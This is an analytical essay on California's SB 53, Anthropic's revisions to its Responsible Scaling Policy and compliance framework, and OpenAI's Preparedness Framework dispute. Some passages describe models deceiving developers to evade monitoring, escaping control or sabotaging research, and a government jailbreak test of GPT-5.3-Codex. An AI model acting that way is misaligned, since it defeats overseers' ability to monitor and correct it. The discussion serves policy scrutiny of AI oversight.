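The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and falls in the value of shares. It also requires a "single incident", so a thousand unconnected frauds that cost $2 million each would not meet it, even though they would do $2 billion of damage.

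A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

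All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results.
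2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The late amendments narrowed some of these categories to events that do actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. Similarly, if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes, or if the damage came from a catastrophic risk. This weakens the reporting system, because near misses are how a regulator would learn of a danger before anybody dies.

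Safety staff can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company that has just reached the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered, but it would have applied when a model did harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 also penalises breaches that hurt nobody. Its penalty clause names only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents, although they are required to do so.

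### What came from the companies and what was new

The legislature acknowledged that it was drawing on the companies' practices. It stated in its findings that major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", and that the problem was uneven reporting. Anthropic similarly described the bill in its letter of support as formalising what it and many competitors already did. The law's provisions on thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights and updates all have counterparts among the common elements that METR found in company policies. The report due at release corresponds to the system card, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and test results, and a developer can comply by including the required information there.

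The new parts mostly concern what happens when a company departs from its own policy. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework had broken a promise but might not have broken any law. The working group noted that an employee who reported this might have no legal protection, since many whistleblower laws cover only illegal acts. Under SB 53 the same conduct is a violation, and the company may not retaliate against safety staff who report it to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The law also went beyond voluntary promises by requiring incident reports to the state, regular summaries of internal risks, and justifications for changes.

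The legislature left companies' most demanding promises out of SB 53. These were the pledge at Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not contain, and the conditions for halting development that most frameworks included. The law requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but a developer could review them carefully and still release the model. If a company's own framework includes a promise to halt, however, the Attorney General can enforce that promise for as long as it stays in the document.

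A commitment may not stay in a developer's framework for long. Suppose a large developer has promised to withhold any model that reaches a certain biological threshold until an outside assessor approves the safeguards. Its newest model reaches the threshold, the assessor wants two more months, and a rival is about to release something similar. If the developer releases the model, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty. But it could first amend the framework so that its own staff can approve the safeguards. On a literal reading of the law, it could then release the model the next day and publish the amendment up to 30 days later. Its release report would still have to summarise the steps it had taken to fulfil the framework. The developer would have to publish a justification for the amendment, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good, and no agency has the power to reject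 the amendment.

A company that foresees this situation has a reason to promise less. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to "obtain an outside assessor's approval," but a promise to "consider outside input where appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. A company may also keep its voluntary policy and write a separate compliance framework for the statute, as Anthropic has done.

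Anthropic argued in its letter that, without a law, competition would give developers more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models grow more powerful. If every large developer must publish its policy and explain each material change, none can cut back quietly. This argument is fair as it applies to disclosure but weaker as it applies to the level of safety, because two rivals can both openly lower their standards and still obey the law.

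With the audits gone, enforcement also depends on the state learning of violations in other ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public will see little of what the state receives, because incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. On the report's measure of commitments, SB 53 therefore improved outside verification less than the earlier version would have, and it left the threshold and most of the consequences to each company.

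Company practice can continue to shape what the law requires. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading developers come to accept weaker practices as best, a framework that adopts them would still address that requirement.

### The evidence on capture

None of this is regulatory capture unless the outcome also went against the public interest. The two main empirical studies of AI companies' influence focus mostly on how companies try to affect policy, and much less on whether those efforts harmed the public.

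In ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts raised academic capture, in which company money and computing resources influence what researchers study. Only agenda-setting and direct advocacy came up more often. Experts in nine interviews raised information management, in which companies withhold information about their models from officials or choose which information to share. Influence through the media came up in seven interviews, and donations and gifts in four. Procedural obstruction and information overload were each mentioned by one expert.

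Some interviewees came fairly close to predicting what later happened in California. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to codify their existing practices, which would spare them new compliance costs and force competitors up to the same level. A think tank executive worried that announcements such as Anthropic's framework "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

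The counts measure which channels these experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they changed any bill. The interviews took place about a year before SB 53 existed. The researchers found interviewees through professional lists, searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of influence mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which makes the answers easier to compare but may have prompted some of them.

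For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. Seven experts drew up the list of mechanisms in weekly meetings over more than ten months. It ranges from lobbying and political contributions to "ethics washing" and retaliation against whistleblowers. The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection the experts had built. It sampled the other 75 from 181 relevant Reuters reports, which it had narrowed down from 24,629 search results. The Reuters reports were published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

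They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 of the articles. The most common mechanisms concerned public argument, or breaking existing laws and interpreting them creatively. About half of the articles contained a narrative justifying the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' own collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Revolving-door appointments appeared in 24 per cent of the experts' articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters ones. The experts had gathered their articles because they were about this kind of influence, and Reuters may not report much lobbying, so neither figure measures how common lobbying is. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each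 article independently, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a recognised method, but another team might well have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their categories also don't record the direction of the influence. They define lobbying as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions, so Anthropic's letter for SB 53 and the trade groups' letter against parts of it would both count. The Reuters articles they use end in March 2025, before the working group had finished its report.

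The committee's analysis is better evidence about SB 53 than either study, because it records that the bill changed in response to its opponents, which establishes influence. Whether that influence left the public worse off depends first on what the law was supposed to achieve. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe will probably see the loss of the audits as a win for industry over the public, while someone more worried about driving research away may see it as a correction.

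Whether the amendments were worthwhile also depends on whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 without them. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, but he had already vetoed an earlier AI bill. Nobody outside his office can say whether he would have signed the version with audits and a $10 million penalty. If he would have, the amendments weakened the bill unnecessarily; otherwise, California has the law because of them.

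### Capture as an argument against any rule

Opponents of regulation also allege capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cautions that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from perceived technological threats may expose it to capture, which is subtler and lasts longer. It considers the risk greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits this description well. But an industry with those advantages can also block a law or weaken it until it does little, which is what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. The risk of capture is a reason to design a law carefully, but it is a reason to have no law only if a captured law would be worse than none.

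A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, names the tactic of alleging regulatory capture to block a rule. It recommends being equally sceptical of companies that argue for regulation and those that argue against it, and suggests checking whether an actor held the same view before it had money at stake. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture.

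Both sides in California look self-interested when viewed with equal scepticism. Anthropic stood to gain from a law that made its rivals do what it already did, while a weaker law would have benefited companies that had done less. Anthropic published its framework two years before it endorsed SB 53, which counts slightly in its favour, but by 2023 it was already selling AI models and a reputation for safety was useful to it.

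The usual charge that large firms want rules to keep small ones out fits SB 53 badly. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish a short report covering items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections, but it does not need a framework. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. A more plausible complaint is that the large developers secured duties they could meet at little extra cost.

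### California as a model for others

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act, which also required a safety framework and incident reports. The version then awaiting the governor's decision was tougher in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, protected whistleblowers who were contractors, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. But it lacked California's requirements for reports on released models and an internal channel for staff concerns. The finished law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

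SB 53 also allows federal rules to take its place in some cases. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A national law modelled on SB 53 could therefore replace it, so the act's lack of an audit requirement matters beyond California.

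From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit the technology, after hearing from companies, academics and others. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must also begin reporting annually on the incidents and whistleblower complaints they have reviewed. These reports will combine the cases and remove the names, so readers will not be able to tell from them whether a particular developer kept its promises.

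## Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance document

Anthropic supported SB 53, and in December 2025 it published a separate document to comply with it, keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Less than ten weeks later, the company rewrote that policy and dropped its best-known promise, to stop developing models it could not yet make safe. Most of the evidence suggests that it did so for reasons other than the law, although the timing suggests that it used the law as an excuse to promise less. The law does seem to have affected some of the smaller promises.

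### The promise to pause

When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, no other company had a frontier safety framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could apply the matching safeguards.

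*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares this sentence with its replacement in version 2.0, from October 2024. Under the new wording, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts the change as a weakening that Anthropic did not disclose.

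Anthropic described the revision differently, stating in its changelog for version 2.0 that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2024 revision narrowed the pause commitment but did not remove it. As late as version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic explicitly committed to stop training if a model became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, and to resume only once that security was in place.

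Anthropic's promise to pause also came with an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could also do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the American government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

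Two smaller changes went in the same direction. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It said that it had finished the latest round three days late and that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The company seems to have been learning from its own reviews, saving money, or both. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

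All of this happened before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the changes of October 2024 came before the bill existed.

### A second document for the law

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that no other major AI company had yet detailed such plans. Anthropic said that the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what the company thought best practice should be, even where this differed from the law.

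If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its statutory framework, the promise to pause would have been enforceable by California's Attorney General from 1 January 2026 until the company amended it. Because Anthropic published a second document instead, the penalty for breaking a statutory framework did not apply to that promise. There is no evidence that Anthropic intended this. The company says it wanted to keep the voluntary policy focused on the worst risks and not have it grow to cover every legal obligation.

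| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Also cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and (since March 2026) harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | Four, each defined by what a model can do | Numbered tiers within four "systemic risk" categories |
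| Consequences | Keep existing safeguards; delay development only under conditions about competitors | Describes the company's approach to mitigation |
| Outside checks | Yearly third-party review of procedure; external review of some Risk Reports | Independent review of security controls |
| Explaining changes | Publishes each new version by its effective date, with a changelog | Publishes a changelog with justifications within 30 days |
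| SB 53 penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The compliance document covers the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it also uses "systemic risk" and "harmful manipulation", terms from the European Code of Practice that do not appear in California's definition. Anthropic therefore seems to have written one document for at least two authorities.

In its voluntary policy, by contrast, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". A footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions SB 53 by name and says the company uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A radiological weapon that killed 200 people would be well above SB 53's bar for a catastrophe, but it would not come close to destabilising the world.

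This higher bar may explain why Anthropic removed some dangers from its voluntary policy. In 2025 its main weapons threshold still included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons thresholds in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological ones. Version 3.0 also removed the references to cyber operations. Cyber operations never had their own threshold, but Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Zhu found that version 3.0 dropped this promise and that the company's account of the revision did not mention it.

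Anthropic gave no reason for removing these risks. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible for radiological weapons but harder to believe for cyberattacks. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers should have legal obligations on four kinds of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations. Yet no entry in the policy's version history up to version 3.3, from May 2026, mentions restoring cyberattacks. On these subjects, the compliance document covers more than the voluntary policy.

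According to Zhu, Section 7.1 of Anthropic's compliance document repeats SB 53's 30-day rule on justifying changes almost verbatim, then commits the company to a changelog, which the statute does not require. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal where it publishes the document, so readers who did not save copies cannot check the company's account of what it changed.

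Changes to the voluntary policy are easier to track. Its old versions are still online, and Anthropic published redlines, copies with every change marked, for five of its eight revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision.

### Which document leads

The revision dates offer some evidence that Anthropic's staff work from the voluntary policy. The company has revised the compliance document three times, each time shortly after revising the policy. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic added new risk tiers to the compliance document six days later. In version 3.3, on 26 May, it changed the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Thirteen days later it changed the same threshold in the compliance document and gave the reason in identical words in the changelog. Version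 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and on 24 July Anthropic revised the compliance document's threshold for automated research, explicitly to match that version. These were the latest versions of both documents in the collection that Zhu assembled in September 2026.

So at least some of the thresholds that California can enforce come from the voluntary policy. This is the reverse of norm absorption, and SB 53 allows it by letting developers set their own thresholds. This also limits how firm a minimum standard the law can provide. If Anthropic raises a threshold in its voluntary policy, it can raise the legal one two weeks later with a one-line justification. The changelog does not state whether the revisions of March, June and July made the thresholds stricter or looser, and the company has withdrawn the texts that would show this.

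### The audit promise

One commitment seems to have moved from the voluntary policy into the compliance document, losing most of its detail. Up to version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans to audit the design and implementation of its security programme and to share the findings with management. It expected this work to include independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessments, an audit of whether a sample of its controls worked in practice, and regular independent tests by renowned experts in breaking into systems.

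Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu found the closest remaining equivalent in the compliance document, where Anthropic states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic also mentions penetration tests, third-party risk assessments and incident rehearsals there.

The new wording still involves outsiders, but it no longer refers to the sampling of controls, the check on threat modelling, the reports to management or the quality of the testers. Under the old wording, an auditor could have checked whether the company had tested a sample of its controls. Almost any security programme that hires an outside tester once a year would fit the new wording.

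The old passage was weaker than its detail suggests, however, because Anthropic had promised only to "develop plans" and had then described what it expected them to contain. The new sentence states outright what the company does, in a document that the Attorney General can enforce. The commitment now covers less, and although Anthropic can be fined for breaching it, that matters little if hardly any conduct would breach the wording. SB 53 did not require the narrower commitment. It requires a description of how a developer secures its model weights, and Anthropic could have included the old passage in that description unchanged. But the threat of fines gives developers a reason to choose wording that is hard to breach.

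The promise may not have moved. Zhu first coded it as removed, then as relocated when repeating the coding. The sentence about independent review comes from the July 2026 version. The December 2025 text is no longer on the portal, so it is unclear whether a similar sentence was already there when Anthropic removed the audit passage from the voluntary policy in February. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic does not connect the two documents on this point. The company committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so the audits may well continue, but the public no longer has a detailed promise to hold it to.

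### What version 3.0 changed

The main change in version 3.0 is that Anthropic separated what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each of four capability thresholds, the policy gives the company's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for all developers.

Anthropic's promises can fall well short of the safety it has publicly said a model needs. One threshold concerns models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. For these models, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its present ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses. But it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal the model or reliably misuse it. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, a level Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft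 by state-level adversaries.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals and apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
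2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

If a rival is equally advanced and careless, neither condition is met and Anthropic does not have to delay. A pause would harm the company most in this situation, which may also be the most likely one. The second condition is hard to meet because it covers all competitors. If there were five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be about 33 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each.

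The company also raised its threshold for automated research. Under the previous policy, the next threshold was a model able to take over the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Reaching it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" identifying the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, the two-years-in-one test.

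Although Anthropic appears to have moved the threshold just before crossing it, it had decided not to rely on that threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 without conceding that the threshold required it.

Version 3.0 made this practice a general duty. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Each report must assess the overall danger and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public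 goals for safety work, which the company says are "not hard commitments".

The policy requires an outside reviewer to examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Version 3.2, from April 2026, slightly strengthened the policy by letting the trust request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer.

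By Zhu's count, version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 existing commitments, strengthened four and added 26 new ones. The count gives a minor clause the same weight as the promise to pause, so it shows the direction of the revision better than its size. Version 3.1, a smaller revision, went in the same direction. Anthropic presented it as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, and Zhu found four commitments weakened and one added. One edit specified that the test for automated research means doubling the pace of AI progress overall, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would probably have been an easier threshold to reach, since progress also depends on computing power. Another edit stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds no commitment because a company can always do that.

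### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, viewed the new policy negatively at first but more positively as they studied it. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, which the company believed would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

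They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the retreat without adding the new reports.

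Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund report that he emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that no one can currently meet the highest security standards, such as RAND's Security Level 5. They also describe Anthropic's argument that if crossing a threshold triggers an enormous burden, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a reason to say no. The announcement about Opus 4.6 makes this concern credible, because the company was by then relying on subjective judgement about a threshold it had an interest in not reaching.

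Karnofsky said the biggest change in the policy was the end of "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. His critics object to the word "implied" and say the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now admits. The policy's text gives both sides some support. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which is hard to read as only implied, but the escape clause had made that commitment conditional since 2024. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that some of those people now trust its other promises less.

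A promise can change behaviour even when the company does not fully keep it, which weakens the argument from honesty. Affirmative action goals had this effect at the federal contractors that Jonathan Leonard studied. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says the policy succeeded as a "forcing function" that made teams do difficult safety work in time. Its 2025 account of the ASL-3 safeguards describes one case, in which the company prepared them early to be ready before it had to apply them. Goals that the company openly treats as softer may put less pressure on its staff.

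The Roadmap's first results do not settle this. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, but these were only to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

### Whether the law was the cause

Anthropic gave a reason unrelated to SB 53 for dropping the pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but said it wanted to prepare.

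Other evidence supports this explanation. The concern about rivals was already in the escape clause of October 2024, and other companies made similar changes before SB 53 became law. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the bill, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider its competitors' risks when deciding on a release. Three leading developers thus loosened their promises by making them depend partly on their rivals, which fits competition or imitation better than the influence of a Californian disclosure law.

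The split into two documents is also evidence that the law did not cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Once Anthropic had a separate compliance framework, it could keep the promise in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty for breaching that framework. SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a lawyer might have worried about a pledge that management no longer meant to honour. There is no public evidence that this happened, and if it did, the law made the company more honest.

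Competition was probably not the only reason. Anthropic's models were approaching its old threshold for automated research, and the company would soon have to meet the requirements attached to higher levels. Its account of the change is consistent with this, since the company complains that some of the old safeguards were unachievable.

The influence of SB 53 and the European Code is easier to see in what Anthropic added. Williams and Freund observe that the contents of the Risk Reports look broadly consistent with the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires and with the reports due under the Code. Anthropic would have had to collect much of this information for the authorities anyway. It went further than California requires by promising to publish the information, since the state summaries are confidential. But Anthropic was writing reports on sabotage risk before version 3.0, so the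 practice also came partly from within the company.

### A floor, or somewhere lower to stand

When Anthropic released the compliance document, it claimed that SB 53 ensured that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. The claim is fair for the transparency practices it referred to, such as publishing a framework. Sixty-seven days later, Anthropic gave up a different kind of commitment, its promise to pause, because of competition. It did so openly, but decency or concern for its reputation explains that openness better than the law does, because SB 53's duty to justify changes applies to the statutory framework, and the promise had never been in a document that Anthropic designated as one.

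SB 53 did set minimum requirements in some areas. It requires Anthropic to maintain a public framework that covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which still has a threshold in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. It also penalizes the company for breaking the promises in that framework. This may have made it easier to trim the voluntary policy, because Anthropic could remove a subject knowing that another of its documents covered it. The same may be true of the security audits. These are the changes in which Anthropic most plausibly fell back on the law's lower standard, though the only evidence is their timing and convenience.

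The law contains no rule about when to pause, so it provided neither a floor nor a lower standard for Anthropic's promise to do so. A stricter law might have saved the promise. Anthropic argued that it could not act alone, and a rule binding every developer would have answered that argument. Karnofsky thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund replied that, by its own logic, the company should then be campaigning much harder for it.

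Anthropic's position on regulation became more demanding. In December 2025 it asked Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements" centred on transparency. Its June 2026 proposal would require developers to show how they had mitigated a defined set of catastrophic risks and to answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the plan as regulation that would apply directly to Anthropic's own business, and notes that the company has used such positions before to set itself apart from competitors that lobby against oversight. The plan may both constrain Anthropic and set it apart. Such a law would require all the largest developers, including Anthropic, to do part of what Anthropic now only recommends to the industry.

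## OpenAI's safety wording under a binding law

Anthropic had a separate compliance document ready before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI didn't publish its own until the end of May. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and so of violating California law. The dispute was over the meaning of one clause, whose wording OpenAI called ambiguous.

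### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. A Safety Advisory Group of staff made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, which the board could reverse.

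OpenAI also promised outside scrutiny. "Qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, and the company would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The main text attached no conditions to either promise, although OpenAI kept control of how often the audits happened. In two example scenarios, it added that the audits would depend on finding effective auditors.

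Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The revision also drops the promise of government access and the audits meant to ensure that OpenAI reported its results accurately. The change log lists none of these changes among its twelve key ones, though it does list a lower priority for safety drills.

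OpenAI continued to allow outside testing after removing the promise to do so from its framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that American and British government institutes had early access to the model. The British testers needed about ten hours to find a jailbreak, a message that gets past a model's safeguards. It worked on about 78 per cent of the requests in a test set when each request could be tried up to 200 times. A company that only wanted to look good would not have published this. But OpenAI could now end such access without breaking its framework, and testing a model is different from auditing the company's own evaluations.

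The revision also changed the list of dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and would instead handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also split up model autonomy. Self-improvement remained a main category, but long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction) became a "research category" with no thresholds of its own. The blogger thezvi strongly disliked this change, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly.

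At least one threshold became stricter. In 2023, a model counted as critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". From 2025, it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier, so the strongest safeguards would apply sooner. OpenAI made all these changes more than five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law probably didn't cause them.

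### The clause about misaligned models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, OpenAI said more cautiously that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule this out and was treating it as High as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and had solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

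A table in the framework lists each threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. For High cybersecurity, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or escaping its test environment. The reason given in the table is that a model with long-range autonomy that can also get around OpenAI's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

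The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the High rating had triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card, where it conceded that the existing wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

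There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The risk column gives only one reason to fear a misaligned model inside the company, and that reason includes autonomy. Under the framework, staff should choose safeguards based on how the harm could occur, and the safeguards column is headed "guidelines". In the separate table of research categories, long-range autonomy also seems to be the finding that calls for a report on misalignment safeguards.

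However, the requirement does not mention autonomy, even though OpenAI wrote other conditions into the same column, such as limiting the safeguards against misuse to external deployment. The appendix cited in the clause is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists claims the company can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use that claim to satisfy it, and no other row of the table refers to this appendix. A lack of autonomy therefore looks like one way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it.

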